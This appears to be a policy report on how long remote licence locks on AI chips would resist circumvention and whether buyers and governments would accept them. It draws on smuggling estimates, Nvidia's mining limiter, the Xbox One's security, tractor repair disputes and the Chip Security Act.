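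## How long a licence lock on AI chips would hold

Nobody has yet had a reason to break a licence lock on AI chips, so any forecast of how long one would last has to start with what attackers could gain by breaking it and how much money and effort that would take.

### When breaking a lock pays

In a simple model, circumvention pays when

N × v > F + N × c

where N is the number of chips, v is the value of unlocking one of them, F is the one-off cost of finding a method, and c is the cost of using that method on each chip. Dividing by N gives v > F/N + c. As the number of chips grows, the one-off cost per chip shrinks towards nothing, but c stays the same.

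The numbers in this table are illustrative, except for the $360, which Kevin Kenney said Deere charged in 2017 for a one-hour visit to authorise a part.

| Case | N | v | F | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, method that copies freely | 100,000 | $25,000 | $20 million | $100 | Gain of $2.47 billion |
| AI chips, physical work on every chip | 100,000 | $25,000 | $20 million | $30,000 | Loss of $520 million |
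| Tractors, copied repair software | 1,000 | $360 | $100,000 | $20 | Gain of $240,000 |
| Tractors, physical work on every machine | 1,000 | $360 | $100,000 | $600 | Loss of $340,000 |

With the freely copied method, an attacker breaks even at about 800 chips. To make the attack unprofitable for 100,000 chips, the lock's designer would have to raise F from $20 million to almost $2.5 billion, which is hardly realistic. Forcing attackers to work on every chip is a much better defence, but only if the work costs more than the chip is worth to them. If the work costs $15,000 a chip, anyone with more than 2,000 chips would still make a profit.

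The tractor figures fit what happened. Cracked copies of Deere's repair program spread because one copy worked on any number of machines. Sick Codes's display jailbreak needed a soldering iron, and it doesn't seem to have become a business.

Petrie likewise thinks chip designers should give priority to stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips. Some of these attacks don't require a software flaw. Someone could steal the key that signs licences, or get an employee of the chipmaker to hide a weakness in the official firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes sabotage during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from governments, because one change could affect a whole production run. Even a government with an excellent laboratory could not realistically alter thousands of finished chips one at a time.

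According to the same review, an imperfect lock is enough against companies and criminals if it makes circumvention more expensive than compliance. This is a sensible standard for a cloud company that qualifies for licences, since breaking the lock would save it only some paperwork and perhaps a fee. But a smuggler can't get a licence at any price, so v is the entire profit on the chip. The same lock could therefore hold indefinitely against the cloud company and fail quickly against the smuggler.

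The model leaves out the risk of arrest and the chance that an attack fails, both of which would help the lock hold longer. It also assumes that attackers want to make money. Sick Codes had no obvious way to earn back the cost of his displays, and a government might pay far more than the market price for chips it couldn't get otherwise.

### What smuggling shows about demand

The large trade in smuggled AI chips gives some idea of N and v. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had taken about 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

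Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. One started from indictments and news reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, and the other from the number of sellers in China and how much they sold. The result is still very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

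Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Customs records also provide some evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

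Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, about 2,000 chips originally priced at some $50 million had a resale value of $103 million, a mark-up of roughly $26,000 each. The illustrative $25,000 comes from this case. If all 466,000 chips originally cost $25,000 each, reselling them at 1.5 to 2 times that price would have brought smugglers between $6 billion and $12 billion above the original cost, before transport and bribes. Newer chips cost more, so the true figure could be higher.

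A single diversion operation can also be big enough to pay for an attack. Of the 12 cases of alleged diversion that Epoch AI lists, nine involved more than the 800 chips needed to break even in the example. The largest, which led to charges against employees of the server maker Supermicro, involved around 80,000. Not all of these allegations have been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

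Smuggled chips now work as soon as someone plugs them in, so these figures overstate what smugglers would earn from locked ones. Buyers would pay less for a chip that might stop working after the next update. Some might instead rent computing power outside China, which US rules generally allow. But even a much smaller trade would leave plenty of money for finding an unlocking method that others could freely copy.

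### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest test of a lock like this on real chips began in February 2021. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who earned coins by running repetitive calculations on graphics cards, were buying cards that Nvidia designed for video games. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would halve the mining speed of its new RTX 3060 so that more of the cards would reach gamers, and would sell miners a separate product.

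An Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the card's chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

Nvidia accidentally removed most of the RTX 3060's mining limiter about two weeks after the card went on sale. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the company released a test driver without the complete limiter. The driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, so the cards accepted it. It also had no expiry date, and copies soon spread widely online. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most large mining companies used Linux.

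Nvidia then restored the limiter in a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, and in May 2021 extended it to newly made versions of several faster cards. This second version lasted longer than the first. In August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, found a way to get 70% of a card's full mining speed. It announced a complete unlock for most models on 7 May 2022, about a year after the second version appeared, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022).

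The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the unlock on one card, and its mining speed rose by about 40%. Two newer models had a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash soon got those to 90% of full speed.

The cost model explains why someone kept trying to unlock the card. In March 2021 an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day in profit. Halving its speed would have reduced that by at least $2.50 a day, or more than $900 a year. A miner with 10,000 cards would have gained over $9 million a year from an unlock, and since the unlock was software, it cost almost nothing to use on each additional card.

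A licence lock would avoid one of the limiter's weaknesses. The limiter had to detect Ethereum mining among the other work a graphics card does, and some miners got more out of their cards by mining a second currency at the same time. Petrie points out that a licence check is simpler because it doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. This advantage disappears if the licence limits only AI training or certain kinds of arithmetic.

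Nvidia's accidental release is a more serious warning for AI chips, because a licence lock would depend on the same sort of signature. Petrie notes that if a chipmaker signs a flawed firmware version, owners who stop updating at that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Smugglers could collect chips with the flawed version and never update them, which rollback protection wouldn't prevent.

Even so, the limiter was at least partly effective for much of the period when mining was most profitable, though it's not clear how many extra cards reached gamers as a result. By the time NiceHash fully defeated it, a much more powerful card, the RTX 3080 Ti, was making only about $3.50 a day and would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum stopped using graphics cards on 15 September 2022. About a month later Nvidia dropped the limiter, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless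 crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found by testing a new driver.

### A games console that held for 12 years

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, shows that a lock can last much longer. Console security is a useful comparison because it mainly exists to restrict the owner, as Help Net Security's *Inside console security* explains. Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so they need to stop people from playing pirated copies.

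In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's design, Chen (2019) said that hackers had opened every earlier console to piracy. The Xbox One had by then held out for almost six years. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen was the first to publicly break its most basic layer, in 2026, by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

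Microsoft's designers used much the same reasoning as the cost model. They assumed the owner would attack the console and could tamper with everything outside the main processor. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that the designers wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. In the model's terms, they set v at $600 and tried to keep c above it.

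Microsoft also limited how much an attacker could gain from any single success. It protected each layer of the software separately and could replace it, so breaking one version didn't open later ones, as RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes. The exception was the small built-in program that begins secure boot, which Gaasedelen attacked and Microsoft can't repair in consoles it has already sold. But the attack works only on early models and is impractical for most owners, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Even after 12 years, F had fallen much further than c.

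Microsoft also gave people fewer reasons to attack the console. Owners could switch it into a developer mode and run their own programs, which satisfied many of the hobbyists who might otherwise have helped the pirates. A licensing scheme that exempted small groups of chips might similarly keep students and academic researchers from looking for a way round it.

Unlocking a $25,000 AI chip, though, would be worth about 40 times what Microsoft assumed for a console, so c would have to be about 40 times higher too. The H100's security features are meant to protect cloud customers from one another, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites RAND's finding that they don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

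The Xbox One is also an unusually good result. Intel has far more experience of making processors than most companies, yet researchers repeatedly found flaws in SGX, a protected area of its chips meant to keep data safe even from the computer's owner. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, studied attacks on circuit boards, including the "modchips" fitted to consoles to play pirated games, and traced them mainly to mistakes in design and implementation. A tamper-proof case would therefore be a poor substitute for careful checking of the licence software inside it.

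### Tractors and AI chips compared

The graphics card and the console each differ from an AI chip in some respects. The tractor does too, and some of its differences suggest that a lock on AI chips would hold longer than one on tractors, while others suggest it would fail sooner.

| Factor | Tractor repair lock | AI chip licence | Harder lock to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' resources | Mechanics, hobbyists and small sellers of software | Smuggling rings, large companies and perhaps governments | AI chip |
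| Need for updates and support | A repaired tractor can run for years without either | Operators want new software and help with failures | Tractor |
| Ease of detection | Cracked software on a laptop leaves little trace | A large data centre is hard to hide | Tractor |
| Physical custody | The owner has the machine | The owner has the chip and may have a laboratory | AI chip |
| Replacement cycle | 20 to 30 years | A few years | Tractor |

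Because owners need support, a licensing authority has some power over those who want to stay within the rules. It could refuse to renew a licence until a signed report from the chip showed that it had the latest firmware. A known flaw would then be useful only until an owner's current licences ran out. Owners who had already broken the lock wouldn't need another licence, but they would lose official support and might have to do without later software.

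Detection depends heavily on where the chips are. Large AI data centres give off heat that infrared cameras can pick up from a distance. An inspector can use that heat to find a data centre, but not to determine whether the computers inside are training an AI model or simulating the weather. If the data centre is in a country that refuses inspections, finding it may not help.

Location checks would still add to c, because smugglers would have to spend money on defeating them. Tavenner quotes the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying nobody can know how much smuggling these costs would deter. He also says enforcement should aim to disrupt large rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. Breaking up the rings would leave each with fewer chips, making it harder for any of them to pay for an attack. But if one ring finds a method that can be copied freely and sells it, the others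 would not need to develop their own.

AI chips are replaced sooner than tractors, which is probably the best reason for optimism about chip licences. A lock that lasted five years would be a disappointment on a tractor, but it could cover most of the time an AI chip is worth smuggling. The manufacturer can also correct hardware mistakes in each new generation.

Petrie's firmware version, added to chips not designed for it, would probably fare about as well as Nvidia's limiter. Organised smugglers might find a partial way round it within months and a complete one within a year or two. A purpose-built lock as good as the Xbox One's could outlast several generations of chips, but only if the chipmaker avoided both a flaw whose exploit can be freely copied and a mistake like Nvidia's. Even the firmware version might be enough against companies that qualify for licences and have a reputation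 to protect.

### AI-found flaws and the December cryptography announcement

These estimates come from attacks that people carried out mostly by hand. AI models are now good at finding flaws in software, which lowers F. If AI cut the illustrative one-off cost from $20 million to $200,000, an attacker whose method could be copied freely would break even at eight chips instead of 800. The physical attack would still lose money at $30,000 a chip, because somebody would have to do the work on each chip.

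The chipmaker can use the same models to look for flaws before it sells the chip. This helps most with code that nobody can change later, and keeping that code short makes it easier to check. The program at the base of the Xbox One's security, with about 19 kilobytes of instructions, is small enough to check very thoroughly. A licence system with several meters, location checks and rules about cluster size would need much more code and would probably contain more mistakes.

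After the sale, the advantage shifts to the attacker. The chipmaker has to find and fix every serious flaw, because a smuggler needs only one. Even after the chipmaker fixes a flaw, a smuggler can still use it on chips that will never receive the fix.

Weak cryptography would be worse than a software flaw, because an attacker could forge licences without touching the chips. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They are in the mathematics, so better programming can't remove them.

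OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. But the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice of 2 December, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

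It is therefore not known whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that chip licences would use. Petrie's later design, with thousands of small security blocks, checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. Anyone who could forge ECDSA signatures cheaply could issue valid licences for every chip of that design. F would be the cost of developing the mathematics, and c would be almost zero.

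The design also builds the public key permanently into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that hardware needs replacing when the cryptography built into it becomes obsolete. Petrie's firmware version could get a new signature method through an update, but the chip would first check the signature on that update. If that signature used the same weak mathematics as the method being replaced, an attacker could forge an update that removes the licence check.

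Chips still being designed can avoid much of this problem. The joint statement says the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. A chip could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, as the Xbox One does, so that a forger would have to break both. Either change would probably need more circuitry than the 40,000 transistors Petrie allowed for each block. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* already describes that budget as tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

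The companies' secrecy gives designers some time, but perhaps not much. They said in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", so a government or company elsewhere could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. A licensing authority might then not detect forgery until it noticed unlicensed chips running.

### Repeal and unlocked rivals

A lock can also end if the government drops the policy behind it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required US developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025. The order didn't involve locks, but a licensing scheme set up by executive order could end just as quickly. A law would be harder to undo, though legislators can weaken it or stop funding its enforcement.

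If the licence rule were repealed, the chips would still stop once their last licences ran out, unless the authority issued licences large enough to last the rest of each chip's life or the chipmaker released firmware without the check. Nvidia could end its mining limiter with one new driver because it controlled both the lock and the software. Governments that shared a licensing scheme would first have to agree on how to end it.

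Buyers could also switch to chips that need no licence. In the cost model, a good unlocked rival lowers v, since a smuggled chip is worth only its advantage over the best alternative. Fewer people would then try to break the lock, but the lock would also restrict buyers less.

The main potential rivals are Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, US controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce advanced chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train models on slower domestic chips at a higher cost.

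How long a licence lock would hold depends partly on how soon buyers can get comparable chips without one, and experts disagree about how close China is to making them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that puts Chinese manufacturing generations behind in important areas, and another that finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. It also describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's chip development. A remote off-switch could have the same effect by giving foreign buyers a reason to pay more for a slower chip that nobody else can turn off.

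This is a bigger problem for purpose-built locks than for Petrie's firmware version, because they would arrive later. If secure licensing hardware doesn't become widespread until 2032 to 2034, the "next few years" in which Epoch AI expects Western chips to keep their appeal in China may be over by then.

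## Whether buyers and governments would accept remote control of AI chips

China reacted to the idea of an American off-switch for AI chips before anyone had built one. PC Gamer reported that in July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to confirm that its H20 chips had no backdoors, which are hidden ways around a device's normal security. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to meet the US export rules of the time.

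Transformer suggests that the regulator's worries came partly from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced two months earlier. The act was meant to locate chips, not shut them down. But the regulator also cited American experts as saying that the technology for shutting down Nvidia's chips remotely was mature, so it seems to have treated tracking and remote disablement as one threat.

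Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Suspicion alone may be enough to reduce sales, but it's hard to tell how much security mattered here, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and a scare about American ones helps with that. Many buyers in China clearly still wanted American chips, since smugglers were supplying hundreds of thousands of them. Some of those buyers might tolerate a lock that the Chinese government would never accept.

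### Nvidia's objections and its change of course

Nvidia answered in August 2025 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." PC Gamer quotes Reber as saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving, a complaint that many of Deere's customers would have recognised.

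Reber argued mainly that a control built into every chip is a security risk, because hackers and hostile governments can look for it and the owner can't remove it. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls while officials kept copies of the keys. A year later the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the officials' access and still use the encryption. The government eventually gave up on the chip.

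This example only partly fits a remote licence. Everyone would know about the licence, so it would not be a secret backdoor. A thief who stole the key for signing licences could make smuggled chips run, but the theft alone would not stop other owners' chips. An attack that kept the licensing authority from issuing new licences would be a greater threat to honest owners, because their chips would begin to stop as the old licences ran out. With weekly licences, a hospital that relied on rented AI chips could lose the use of them within days.

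Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Transformer explains that either kill switches or tracking could make overseas customers trust Nvidia's chips less and buy from a competitor.

By late 2026 Nvidia had changed its position on tracking. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States must use its location software, and said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due in Congress the next day to answer questions about how the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

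Nvidia had less to lose in China by then. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill of his, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Banks had good reason to be suspicious, but Nvidia has not contradicted Reber's post, because it has accepted tracking and not a kill switch.

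### The dispute over feasibility

Trade associations mostly questioned the act's cost and whether tracking would work. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby group TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to reconsider the act's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, and said the act could cost too much without achieving its goals.

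The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group that supports the act, replied that the associations were asking for the impossible, because they wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any law required anyone to deploy it. The group also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and quoted Nvidia as saying that software location checks were "technically feasible to develop."

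Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia supports the Center's side. MIT Technology Review published it on 12 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises it. Foster said that when he raised technical safeguards, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." He added that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

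Only Foster's side of the conversation is public, and he is a cosponsor of the act. But he is also a former physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the engineers. Nvidia's location software also makes his account easier to believe. According to MIT Technology Review, the admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. That assessment is a little hard to reconcile with the remark quoted by the Center for AI Safety, unless Nvidia meant only that it could write the software, not that it could meet the act's requirements.

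Foster was describing a conversation about tracking. The conversation doesn't show that Nvidia could build a secure licence, or whether customers would accept one.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would require chips to be tracked and would also stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Blocking start-up in this way is very close to a remote licence. But the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House on 15 May, required chipmakers only to verify where their chips were, not to stop them from working, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

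In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the act by 42 votes to 0. Colorado's tractor repair bill passed its Senate committee by 4 votes to 3. Politicians evidently found it much easier to support tracking exported chips than making a manufacturer share its repair tools. The committee had also made the act easier for industry to accept.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
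|---|---|---|
| Deadline after the act becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Technology that verifies its location | A reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Does inspection alone satisfy the rule? | No | Yes, if the Commerce Department chooses it |
| Does a diverted chip stop working? | No | No |

Under the March version, the Commerce Department would choose from several mechanisms, which Newsroom America says include inspections, statements by the companies involved and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The Center for AI Safety sees this flexibility as a strength because on-site audits would suit data centres that stay off the internet for security.

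Rehman, who read the March text but claims no legal expertise, sees loopholes in it. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence first. The mechanism also only has to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman thinks a year is far too long and blames industry pressure for the change.

Opponents had called the original 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. But location checks may not need a new design, and Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that they could be rolled out in as little as six months. If so, the committee gave chipmakers about twice as long as they may need.

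The act would also make exporters tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. This requirement depends on the exporter still being in contact with whoever has the chip. Smugglers often buy through a third-country shell company that later disappears, so an honest exporter might have nothing to report.

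Transformer points out that the act does not require a kill switch, but it does provide for a study of stronger mechanisms. The May 2025 bill listed some for the government to examine, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions, and a remote licence would be one such way. A foreign buyer could therefore reasonably worry that the act's location checks were only a first step.

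### Where the act stood in December 2026

Supporters tried to pass the act and two other measures as part of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to the headline of Chow (2026).

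Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026) reports that Scott was still talking on 7 December about measures that could pass that month.

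The Chip Security Act was therefore still pending, with a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But its inclusion is not certain until the text appears. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep another chip export measure out of that year's bill.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would return to his original idea and introduce a stricter bill, which would require licences to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. Congress has so far considered tracking, which leaves the chip running, so the 42 to 0 vote is a poor guide to how it would vote on remote licences.

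### Did farmers reject remote control?

Farmers' dispute with Deere does not show that chip buyers would reject remote licences, because farmers were fighting the repair lock, not remote control in general. They did not go to court over immobilisers, which protect them from thieves, and the 2026 settlements left Deere's remote link unchanged. Even some of Deere's critics were pleased when someone disabled the harvesters stolen from Melitopol.

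Most farmers did not want Deere to give up all control of its software. Under the FTC order, a new controller still needs a file from Deere, yet Willie Cade, a sceptical repair advocate, said the order gave farmers hope. Farmers objected mainly to the terms on which Deere used its control. This is mildly encouraging for chip licences, because an authority could offer better terms from the start. But no farmer has had to renew a licence every week to keep a working tractor running, so there is no record of how farmers would react.

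Some politicians also see no conflict between loosening manufacturers' control over tractors and tracking chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wrote to Deere about farmers' problems with repairs, supports all three chip measures. She told the Senate hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." A person can object to a company profiting from control over its customers' machines and still want a government to know where dangerous technology has gone.

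### Whether farmers' reasons apply to chip buyers

Farmers resented paying a dealer to approve work that they or a local mechanic had already done. A government authority would have no repair business to protect, but it might serve only one country's public. In its November statement, Nvidia said that export limits should protect national security and "sustain America's ability to compete and lead". A Malaysian or Chinese buyer could reasonably read that as a commercial aim.

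A licence meant to prevent dangerous training runs would have a better claim to serve everyone, and that claim would be much more convincing if the licence also applied to the country that controlled it. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so an American company can train whatever it likes on untracked chips at home. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but other countries would see a safety licence with the same gap as a way of keeping them behind.

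Downtime is a less certain objection. Jared Wilson lost nearly $30,000 worth of soybeans while he waited four days for a dealer. A cloud company that rented out 10,000 chips at, say, $2 an hour each would lose $480,000 for each day its licences lapsed. But a lapse is easier to prevent than a broken valve during harvest, because the company would know the expiry date and could apply early for renewal.

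Farmers turned against repair locks after their equipment broke down, so a licensing system that hardly ever stopped an honest owner's chips might attract little anger. That could change quickly after one bad failure, which might stop thousands of chips at once and harm a cloud company's customers as well as the company itself.

A farmer with a complaint about Deere's 2023 agreement could only ask for another meeting. A licensing law could give chip owners in the country that passed it much better recourse. A foreign owner would still have to appeal to the government that set the rule, which is a serious weakness if the dispute is about that government's motives.

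### Whether chip buyers could resist

Even though farmers could vote, it took them more than a decade to get Deere's reprogramming tools. Foreign chip buyers have no vote in American elections, and American companies that buy chips for use at home have little reason to campaign against the Chip Security Act. Foreign resistance might therefore do less to make Washington drop a chip lock than farmers' complaints did to loosen Deere's.

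Some buyers have little choice about accepting Nvidia's new rules. Martin reports that the changes matter particularly for Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore. These partners will probably install the software because nobody else sells comparable chips in large numbers. Installing it would not mean that they accept it willingly. Farmers kept buying Deere tractors throughout the repair dispute, even though many of them were furious.

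Unlike farmers, foreign governments could also fund a competitor. Transformer describes the fear that tracking alone would make Chinese companies such as Huawei more attractive. A modest tracking rule probably wouldn't make a cloud company choose a much slower chip, but an off-switch controlled from Washington might lead an army or a government ministry to do so, because it would care less about the price.

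The fight over tractor software locks suggests that buyers will put up with a remote lock while they need the seller's chips, and that how hard they try to escape it will depend on how often it fails and whom they think it serves.

### Two lessons from the emissions shutdown

The emissions shutdown is better evidence than the repair lock of how people treat a lock with a public purpose, and both supporters and opponents of chip licences can cite it. Supporters can point out that tractors have had these shutdowns since about 2011. Most of the complaints were about false alarms and repairs that owners couldn't finish, not about the goal of cleaner air. California's regulators also credit the cuts in engine power with reducing tampering with trucks.

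Opponents can point out that in 2025 the EPA gave farmers far more time before the power cuts, and that in July 2026 it proposed ending the cuts for new engines. The Justice Department also stopped prosecuting people who sell defeat devices for road vehicles. The public purpose of the cuts had not changed, since nitrogen oxides were still as harmful. But a farmer who loses a crop can win sympathy by describing the loss, while people whose asthma would have been worse without the shutdown don't know that it helped them.

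A chip licence would have the same problem. If it prevented a disaster, nobody could easily prove it, while everyone would notice if it shut down a data centre by mistake. People could also say that the licence existed to help a rival country. Nobody could say that about the emissions shutdown, because it applied to every farmer and manufacturer alike, but it still lost political support within about 15 years.

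The emissions case is a stronger warning about licences for domestic training runs than about licences for chips sold abroad. The people who lost harvests to the emissions shutdown were American voters, and the EPA answers to an American president. A government is much less likely to relax a rule because it inconveniences foreign companies, particularly those in a country it sees as a rival.

### The power to switch off other people's computers

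Even a licence that worked perfectly would give its issuer a great deal of power. As more hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, the ability to stop their chips becomes a means of coercion. A government could threaten to stop another country's chips during a trade dispute, and might never need to do it. It could also refuse licences to a domestic company that had criticised it. Better service would not answer this objection, because it applies even if the issuer isn't greedy and the technology is reliable.

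A dispute over satellites shows why a friendly government might worry too. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says that curbs on Starshield, a satellite network run by the US company SpaceX, are hampering his country's drone defences. SpaceX has denied throttling the network, Newsroom America reports. Whoever is right, Ukraine depends during a war on a system that a foreign company controls, and remote control won't always work in its favour as it did at Melitopol.

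One reply is to make several governments sign each licence. If a chip needs signatures from k of n governments, any n − k + 1 of them can block a licence by refusing to sign. With five governments, it takes three refusals to block a licence that needs three signatures, but only two if it needs four.

Sharing keys protects against one government acting alone, but not against allies who hold most of the keys. If approval required three of five signatures, and the United States and two allies held three of the keys, they could approve their own chips and refuse everyone else's. Lowering the requirement to two signatures would let China and one partner approve their own chips, so the other three could no longer shut them down. But China and its partner could then also approve a training run that the other three thought dangerous, and any other rule that protected a country from being shut down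 would have the same drawback.

Shared keys also give foreign governments little protection if the US government can order an American chipmaker to replace the keys through a firmware update. Foreign governments would need some control over those updates too, and chipmakers would probably resist that.

Another reply is to keep the scope narrow. A licence that applied only to very large clusters would not affect ordinary users such as hospitals renting a few chips, and it would be a much weaker means of coercion. But it would be hard to convince buyers that the scope will stay narrow. Foster's plan for a stricter bill, announced before Congress had passed the first one, won't reassure them. However, the Chip Security Act became looser between May 2025 and March 2026, so such rules do not always expand.

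Permissions built permanently into the hardware would convince buyers more than a promise in a law, because a later government could not vote to remove them. But the governments most worried about dangerous AI are likely to want room to tighten the rules, which buyers have reason to fear.

A treaty could settle in advance who may refuse a licence and on what grounds. Under the closest precedent, the control of nuclear material, many countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites, but the agency cannot shut down their reactors remotely. This suggests that governments may accept location checks and inspections much more readily than a remote licence.

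A chip treaty would also be harder to leave than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can withdraw from that treaty on three months' notice, and its reactors don't stop when it leaves. A country that left a chip treaty would lose its computing power as soon as its last licences ran out. That would discourage members from leaving to start a dangerous project, but it would also give a cautious government a strong reason not to join.

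## Repair, resale and appeal for licensed AI chips

Disputes between governments over chips would be rare, but chips in any large data centre break all the time. Farmers turned against Deere's locks when their machines failed, so owners of licensed AI chips might judge a licensing scheme largely by how it handled repairs.

### How often AI chips fail

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. With the usual eight chips per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day.

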